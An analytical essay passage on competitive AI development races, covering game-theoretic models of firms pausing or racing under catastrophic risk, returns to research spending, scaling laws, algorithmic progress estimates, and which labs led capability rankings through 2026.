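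This restraint weakens if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and if the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens.

Distrust does more damage. In another example, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and firms take an average of two units of time to notice a stop. By the paper's formulas, both firms race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, they might both stop at once or both race to disaster. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. These thresholds are low because the chance of disaster in this example is so high, at 63 percent in each unit of time.

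Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Stopping is permanent in that model, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. There is danger only while the leading firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

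What they do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how much the danger reduces the value of racing from the threshold. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate u, its rival's progress lowers them at rate v, and safety advances at a fraction s of the firms' top speed. There are two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − s)(u − v)

upper cutoff = (1 − s)u

With the paper's example values of u = 2, v = 1 and s = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the danger to the firms is too small to deter them from racing, and pacing forever is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.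 These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold.

The pacing strategy offers less protection if AI is already well ahead of safety. A firm far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing even under that strategy. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because if rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a product, the firm can build a lead before they respond. In the middle range, pacing may then continue only if rivals see the progress soon after it happens.

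### Why the models disagree

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms hold back when the danger is great enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making the shared catastrophe larger does not restrain them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can also race when AGI has a negative expected value.

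The models in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and *Racing to Ruin* differ mainly in how rivals respond when one firm stops. In the first, firms choose only once, so a firm that stops doesn't change its rivals' plans. It gives up its own chance of winning, and most of the danger remains. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival sees the firm stop and stops too, once the technology is dangerous enough. Whether danger restrains AI companies may therefore depend on what they can observe about each other and whether they expect rivals to show restraint in return.

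*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh show that if an existing system can still cause a disaster, firms weigh how fast the danger is growing, and a high but constant danger doesn't stop them. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because the firms have less to lose. Gan attributes half of the hazard at full speed to systems already in use. If that is roughly right, a more dangerous technology might produce less restraint than *Racing to Ruin* predicts.

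Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's models, except when trust is moderate. But it can increase the danger in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where competitors choose their safety levels only once and so cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

The models also differ on what happens when one lab slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a small slowdown makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would earn without it. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large. Gan's baseline is exactly three times, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown, but they slow down somewhat in response to a large one.

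In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra money can make the race safer because firms may spend it on safety. Gan rules this out by assuming that the share each lab devotes to safety is fixed and that safety researchers learn no faster when the lab has more chips. Additional computing power therefore speeds up only capability research.

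## How much progress does additional AI research spending buy?

The models in the last section rely on assumptions about how much progress extra spending buys. Gan, for example, assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. AI researchers have tried to measure such returns, but most of their estimates describe how much an AI model improves with a larger training run, or how fast the whole field becomes more efficient. A race model instead needs an estimate of how much faster a single lab would advance if it spent more.

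AI labs spend their research budgets mainly on computing power for final training runs, computing power for experiments, and researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how labs divide the money. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Another estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. The lab with the largest model is therefore not necessarily the one that spends the most on research.

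Researchers can also measure the result in several ways. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Benchmark scores show how many test questions the model gets right. Efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles if a new method halves the compute needed.

### Diminishing returns to training compute

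A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run. The best known one, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, is

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If a lab divides its compute well between a bigger model and more text, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of total compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for this is 0.154.

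Suppose E is 1.9 and a $1 million training run gives a loss of 3.9. These starting numbers are invented, but the exponent is the fitted one.

| Cost of training run | Loss | Improvement on the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.90 | |
| $10 million | 3.30 | 0.60 |
| $100 million | 2.88 | 0.42 |
| $1 billion | 2.59 | 0.29 |

Each run costs ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093, measured with different training text and a different way of splitting it up. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

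A small improvement in loss can still make a model much more useful. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after they adjusted for guessing, the developer and the release date. That would raise a score of 20 percent to about 36 percent, or 50 percent to 69 percent. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the slope fitted by Cunningham and colleagues implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

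Researchers have revised scaling laws since first fitting them to language models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into bigger models. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Later studies traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the experiments.

More recent work shows that these scaling laws leave out important sources of progress. Labs now spend heavily on training models to reason at length before they answer, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the scaling laws for this stage remain largely unpublished. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved capabilities as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although these models cost more to run. Epoch AI's February 2026 article *The least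 understood driver of AI progress* points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier explanation.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly gain in efficiency. A rate of 3× means a lab needs a third as much training compute to reach the same level of performance a year later. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the gains come from better data as well as better algorithms.

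*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted a scaling law in which the same model size and amount of text count for more each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability.

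| Source | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Fitted to models from 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2× to 50× | Fitted to the combined benchmark scale |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | Judgment, including reasoning training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | | Trend in the most efficient models, 2023–2025 |

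The ranges for the two papers by Ho and colleagues come from Epoch AI's summary. MIRI's lower figure is the median across capability levels, and its higher figure is a subjectively weighted average. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×.

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Few models have known training compute, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold efficiency gain in a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that choosing an easy performance target makes better algorithms look less important, because early models can reach it simply by using more compute. The 2024 paper assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has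 argued that this assumption could make the paper's estimated rate of progress as much as nine times the true rate.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. A follower can copy published methods or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). In one early case, distillation preserved 97 percent of a model's capabilities using 3 percent of the original training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the large model, which the follower didn't have to buy.

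Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute that a major developer needed to score about 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. Progress shared by the whole field, measured across all models, amounted to only a factor of 7.5. Fast catch-up progress therefore shows that followers can reach an old level cheaply, but not that a leader can develop new capabilities cheaply. It may even make developing them less valuable if rivals can soon match the result for less money.

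### Do large-scale innovations favour the biggest spender?

Some innovations save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, while others save a larger proportion in larger runs. If most progress comes from the second type, the lab with the most compute might gain the most from new ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without various innovations, including the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Most individual changes less than doubled training efficiency. The tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the innovations overlapped.

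The researchers then compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times as compute-efficient, and that correcting the 2020 advice about model size added a further factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88 percent of their estimated total gain of 3,360-fold. For very small training runs, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

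The largest model tested had 29 million adjustable values, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones, but the rivals in a race may all be large. Their measurements imply that a lab with twice its rival's training compute would have a reducible loss about 4.5 percent lower if both used LSTMs, and about 6.2 percent lower if both used Transformers. The switch to Transformers therefore makes outspending a close rival only slightly more worthwhile. Against a rival with a thousandth of the compute, the switch increases the difference from about 37 to 47 percent, so it mainly adds to the largest labs' advantage over small ones.

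Large budgets may matter more for discovering such innovations. If an idea helps only in large runs, a lab that can afford only small tests may discard it. Small tests can also favor ideas that fail in large runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab with more compute for experiments can find out which ideas are worth using before it commits to a final run. This advantage disappears if the lab publishes what it learns. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and every rival with enough chips could then use it.

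In a study of larger models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. That growth alone would have more than accounted for the improvement in performance. But the compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and the data leave out reasoning models and end in March 2025. The comparison also spans two years, so it's better evidence of how the frontier moved than of which of two labs would have got there first.

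### What a larger research effort buys

To get from yearly progress to the return on research, one has to account for how fast research effort grew. Economists usually start with a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In one version,

yearly growth in efficiency = effortᵉ / efficiencyᵇ

The exponent e is the research elasticity, and b measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey ways of estimating this law in different fields and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

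When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort equals e divided by b, which economists call the return to research. A return of 1 means that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, following the 2024 estimate. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at leading labs grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. These assumptions give a rough estimate of 1 for the return.

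Other plausible inputs give quite different answers:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Epoch AI favours the 10× rate, which suggests a high return. But it thinks existing estimates overstate research's contribution, because part of the efficiency gain came from applying a few innovations in ever larger training runs. If larger runs produced half of the gain on a log scale, every return in the table would be half as large.

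Even a reliable figure for the return wouldn't determine the elasticity that race models use. The return is 1 whether the elasticity and b are both 1 or both 0.1. In the first case, a lab that doubles its effort immediately works twice as fast. In the second, it works only 7 percent faster at first, and its advantage builds slowly over many years. Gan's assumed elasticity of one half is compatible with these estimates, but so are many other values.

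The return also has surprisingly little effect on how many months ahead a bigger budget puts a lab. Suppose Lab A always has twice Lab B's research effort, both triple their effort every year, and neither learns from the other. Lab B reaches any given level of effort 7.6 months after Lab A. If both follow the same law and have been growing this way for a long time, Lab B also reaches any given level of efficiency 7.6 months later. The lag is the same whether the return is 0.5 or 2, because a higher return widens the gap in efficiency but also makes Lab B's efficiency grow faster.

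If both budgets stopped growing, the elasticity would matter much more. If Lab A took five years to reach an efficiency level from scratch, Lab B would take about seven years at an elasticity of 0.5 and ten years at an elasticity of 1.

### Can researchers replace chips?

If a lab can't buy more chips, it might hire more researchers to design better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how well this works. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

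Their method uses the change in wages relative to the price of computing power. Wages rose faster, so if chips can do much of what researchers do, labs should have started using a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, and if it is near zero, adding more of one is almost useless without more of the other.

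Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What counts as research compute | Estimated elasticity of substitution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power for research | 2.58 | Researchers and compute replace each other |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Researchers and compute need each other |

The second version accounts for experiments becoming more expensive as models grow. The estimate is negative, which is impossible in the theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

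The difference matters for a lab that has plenty of money but few chips. Suppose it doubles its research staff but keeps the same computing power, and both inputs started out equally important. Its research effort rises by about 47 percent if the elasticity is 2.58 and not at all if it is zero. The difference matters less for a rival that can double both inputs, because its research effort doubles in either case.

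Both results are open to doubt because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate of 90 percent for experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and don't claim to know which version is right.

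Labs' budgets offer a rough alternative. If a lab spends its money as efficiently as it can, an input's share of the budget shows how much a small increase in that input would add to research effort. For example, if salaries are a third of research spending, 10 percent more researchers would add about 3 percent. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, budget shares reflect what a lab believes about its inputs, and the lab may be wrong.

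*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how a shortage of researchers could also limit what compute can buy. In the model, some research tasks need people, and the different tasks can't easily replace each other. If, for illustration, people have to do half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited compute can raise research capacity to only four times what the people could achieve alone.

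### Why an elasticity doesn't settle who wins

A lab's chance of winning depends on luck as well as on how much progress its spending buys, because decisiveness is the elasticity divided by the spread of luck. None of the estimates above measures luck.

The closest thing to a measure of luck comes from Mertens and colleagues. After accounting for training compute, developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold. Some of this must be luck, because labs can't fully predict how a training run will turn out. But labs' choices also contribute to the gap. A model built for coding may do badly on a test of general knowledge, and labs tuned some models more carefully than others. Treating the whole gap as luck would therefore make races look more random than they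 are.

The table shows Lab A's chance of being ahead when it spends twice as much as Lab B, under different assumptions about how much of the gap is luck. Progress here means training compute multiplied by efficiency, and luck follows the same lopsided bell curve as in the earlier formula.

| Elasticity of progress to spending | Luck explains the full 41-fold gap | Luck explains a 5-fold gap | Luck explains a 1.5-fold gap |
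|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 66% | 93% |
| 1 | 64% | 79% | 99.5% |

If luck explains the full gap, doubling the elasticity raises Lab A's chance of winning by only 7 percentage points. With an elasticity of 1, Lab A's lead could give it anything from a modest advantage to near-certain victory, depending on how much of the gap luck explains.

Labs could supply better evidence by recording how well they expect a model to perform before a large training run, which researchers usually predict anyway, and how well it actually performs. These records would show how much the results depend on luck once a lab has chosen its budget and methods. They would have to include abandoned runs, because released models are mostly the successes. Planned and actual dates for research milestones would also help, since a race depends on when each lab reaches them.

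An experiment could measure both the elasticity and luck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, which would also show how well one replaces the other. The average difference between well-funded and poorly funded teams would show how much progress extra spending buys, and the spread among equally funded teams would show how much luck matters. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or compute. The managers' answers could help estimate the elasticity but would be of little use for measuring luck.

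The results for teams would still need some adjusting to apply to whole labs. A lab with twenty teams depends less on luck than any one team does if the teams pursue different ideas, because it can survive several failures. If all twenty depend on the same idea, they may fail together.

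## Do the largest investors in AI lead?

Until someone runs such experiments, the main evidence on decisiveness is the record of which companies spent the most and which had the best models. Few companies disclose their research spending in detail. The companies with the largest data centres often don't have the best models, but the size of a company's data centres is a poor guide to how much it spends on research.

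Anthropic reported its spending on computing in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. The estimate leaves out researchers' salaries. Anthropic's main rivals have not published comparable figures. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, and Google and Meta publish research budgets only for the whole company, including work on phones and headsets.

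Capital spending, which is what a company pays for buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment, is easier to find, but it leaves out equipment the company rents. Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, so much of the equipment behind its research is counted in those companies' capital spending. Capital spending also includes chips used to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. And companies often order chips long before they use them. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

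Meta reported $72.2 billion of capital spending for 2025, and xAI operated the world's largest AI data centre in September 2026, by Epoch AI's ranking. Neither was at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in the edition that Epoch AI used for an analysis in July 2026. These are the scores of recent models from seven companies:

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.3 |
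| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 161.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 17 | 148.9 |

OpenAI had passed Muse Spark's score about four months before Meta released the model, and Grok 4.3 Beta's score at least eight months before xAI released it. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but xAI trails the leaders by more than that.

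This comparison doesn't show that money is useless, because a data centre that was the largest in September may have done little for a model that came out in April. xAI, which some sources now call SpaceXAI, also rents chips to Anthropic, a rival that has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available.

A more direct test is to compare xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5. xAI used five to eight times as much training compute, depending on the estimate, yet Grok 4 scored 147.1 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both models speculative. The comparison shows that a larger training run can produce a lower-scoring model. It doesn't show that the company with the larger research budget got the lower score, because OpenAI may have spent more than xAI on experiments.

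### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on each day since OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the top spot, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Companies held the lead for longer than individual models did, because a new OpenAI model often replaced an older one, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. The table groups the days in the lead by company up to September 3, 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. It counts Claude Fable 5 as the leader from the day Anthropic released it.

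| Company in front | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | April 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | June 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
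| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 86 |

OpenAI led for 79.9 percent of the 1,269 days, Anthropic for 16.5 percent and Google for 3.5 percent. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and the median company lead lasted about 12 weeks. Amazon and Microsoft, which both spend heavily on data centres, never led.

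The last row is doubtful. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests, and in the July edition GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. If OpenAI kept the lead all summer, its share rises to about 87 percent and Anthropic's falls to about 10. GPT-5.5 Pro is also a more expensive version that does more work on each answer. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, so Anthropic leads by more than two points if such versions are excluded. The count also assumes that no other company took the lead in July or August, because the July analysis covers releases only up to June.

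Companies don't release every model as soon as it works. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI lists without a score. If that model was good enough to top the index from mid-April until June 9, Anthropic's share would be about four percentage points higher. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. If the version it announced was as good as the one it released, OpenAI was already ahead during the 22 days in spring 2025 for which the table lists Google as the leader.

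### An estimate of decisiveness

If days in front stand in for the chance of winning, rearranging the ratio formula gives a rough value for its exponent:

r = ln(odds) / ln(spending ratio)

OpenAI led for 1,014 days and Anthropic for 210, which gives odds of 4.8 to 1. The days come from observed scores, but the spending ratios in the table are assumptions.

| Days counted | Odds, OpenAI to Anthropic | r if OpenAI spent twice as much | r if OpenAI spent three times as much |
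|---|---|---|---|
| All, with Fable 5 leading from June 9 | 4.8 to 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| All, with GPT-5.5 Pro keeping the lead | 8.9 to 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Fable 5 leading, without GPT-4's 352 days | 3.2 to 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Most of these values imply that spending matters more than it would in a lottery where each dollar buys a ticket, and all of them are well above the 0.44 implied by Gan's assumptions. But the calculation attributes everything that helped OpenAI to its spending. If OpenAI spent twice as much and each dollar was also 2.4 times as effective, because of better researchers or an earlier start, r would be only 1.

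Google's record suggests that something besides spending mattered. Anthropic led for 4.7 times as many days as Google. For spending alone to explain this at r = 2.3, Anthropic would have to have spent about twice as much on research as Google. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic was a start-up that rented chips from Google and took investment from it.

The record also contains perhaps only ten separate races in 1,269 days, because a company that leads one day will almost certainly lead the next. GPT-4's lead alone accounts for 28 percent of the time. If there were ten independent races and the company that spent twice as much won eight of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of winning would run from 44 to 97 percent. The corresponding r could be anything from slightly below zero to above 5.

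Success also brings in money. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if the company meets performance targets.

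A company's revenue growth may slow when it slips in the rankings. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, after growing by about 140 percent in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. If companies spend more because they lead, comparing spending with rank overstates the effect of spending on rank.

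Release dates can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose Lab A's internal research is always one month ahead of Lab B's. Each lab releases its latest model every four months, and Lab B's releases fall halfway between Lab A's. When Lab B releases a model, Lab A's newest public model is two months old. Lab B is only one month behind, so its new model is better than Lab A's public one. It stays better for two months, until Lab A releases again. Each lab therefore has the best public model half the time, as it would if the lead were decided by chance, even though Lab A's research is always ahead.

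The estimate of r could therefore be too high or too low. A better estimate would need several years of research spending for each company, measured the same way, and the dates when each company first reached a given level internally.

### How closely others follow

Even if spending determines who is first, the lead may not last long. Researchers often measure the lag by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points. The increase is small enough that the timing of a few releases could explain it.

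How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. In the July edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

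Lags on specialised tests fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

Even when the lag is short, the difference in quality at any given time can be clear. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model that was 3.4 months old, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

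Comparisons with open-weight models also leave out some Chinese models and the closest rivals. Alibaba keeps Qwen3.7-Max closed, and it scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 a month earlier. The lag between the top two companies can be much shorter. Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro less than seven weeks after OpenAI released it.

### Compute, methods or copying?

The gaps between companies have three main explanations, which can all be partly true. Leaders may have more computing power, they may have better methods that they keep secret, or followers may stay close by copying. Money is more likely to decide who comes first if computing power explains most of the gap, but a richer rival may fail to catch up if secret methods do. Copying mainly shortens the lag, because someone has to build the original first.

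Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that compute matters most. More compute lets a lab train larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. According to an analysis of company plans cited in the paper, Huawei's chips will provide only 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The paper also reports that executives at Chinese labs call the chip shortage a main constraint.

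Chinese labs are only months behind, which is odd if compute matters so much. On the last section's assumptions, a lab with a tenth of the leader's research effort would be about 25 months behind if it learned nothing from the leader. Under the same assumptions, a lab would need 50 to 70 percent of the leader's effort to be only four to seven months behind. So if Chinese labs have a small fraction of the leader's resources, something other than their own research effort is narrowing the gap.

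Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' progress to talent, access to restricted chips, and distillation. Some labs use smuggled chips or rent American ones in other countries. Anthropic's paper describes labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk for distillation. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who calls the practice a shortcut that saves labs from building their own data pipelines.

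This is evidence that distillation happens, but it doesn't show how many months distillation saves. Anthropic doesn't estimate that, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with these labs and wants the government to restrict them. Published research, staff who change jobs, and methods that Chinese labs developed themselves could also explain a short lag. Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within half a point of it, with less than a hundredth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Matching a level of performance usually takes much less compute than reaching it first, so this result doesn't show whether DeepSeek copied anyone.

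Restricted models offer a possible test of how important distillation is, because followers can't easily collect answers from a model that only selected partners can use. If distillation is important, Chinese labs should take longer to match Claude Mythos Preview than they took to match models that anyone could buy access to. The comparison would be imperfect, since a company may restrict a model because it is unusually capable, which would also make it harder to match.

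Mertens and colleagues also used their comparison of 809 models to estimate how much company-specific methods, which they call "secret sauce", affect performance. Across all the models, differences between developers accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in performance, and differences in training compute accounted for about 32 percent. In some groups of models from major developers, the developer's share reached 34 percent.

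They found that secret methods played a much smaller role at the frontier. The growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would alone have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 18, while the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's methods raised them by about a third. Methods mattered far more for small models. The compute that a major developer needed to score about 15 percent fell 50-fold, and company methods and progress shared by the whole field contributed about equally to that fall.

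Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. But the example of Grok 4 suggests that having the most compute may not be enough to stay ahead. If every serious contender can afford a frontier training run, methods and luck could determine which of them leads, even though compute explains most of the gap between them and everyone else.

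The estimates for individual companies are too imprecise to settle this. Meta would need about twice as much training compute as OpenAI to reach the same score in the regression on all models, and about 30 times as much in the regression on the 61 larger models from major developers. The second figure could help explain Meta's rank, but it rests on few models and on outside guesses about OpenAI's compute. Adding the ten reasoning models that the study leaves out also lowers the estimate of how much progress at the frontier depends on compute.

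The study also cannot separate secret methods from copying. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a developer's secret sauce, along with better data and engineering. A developer that trained its models on the answers of a rival's model would therefore appear to have excellent methods of its own.

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 analysis of competition in generative AI by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, gives reasons to doubt that methods can protect a leader for long. Patents offer little protection because Google's researchers published the basic design of the Transformer, and courts often treat software ideas as too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better because engineers learn much of the skill of training a model on the job, but its protection weakens as they move between companies.

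They expect a few large companies to dominate anyway, because those companies control things that every developer needs: computing power, the means to serve a model to customers, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. On this view, money and existing businesses determine who can compete at all, but not necessarily which competitor comes first.

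Azoulay and colleagues predicted that large companies would confine newcomers to building applications on other companies' models. Anthropic's record partly contradicts this, because it has led the index at least twice while renting its chips. But it still depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and develop or sell competing models. Their cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

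## Will AI that does AI research let the leader pull away?

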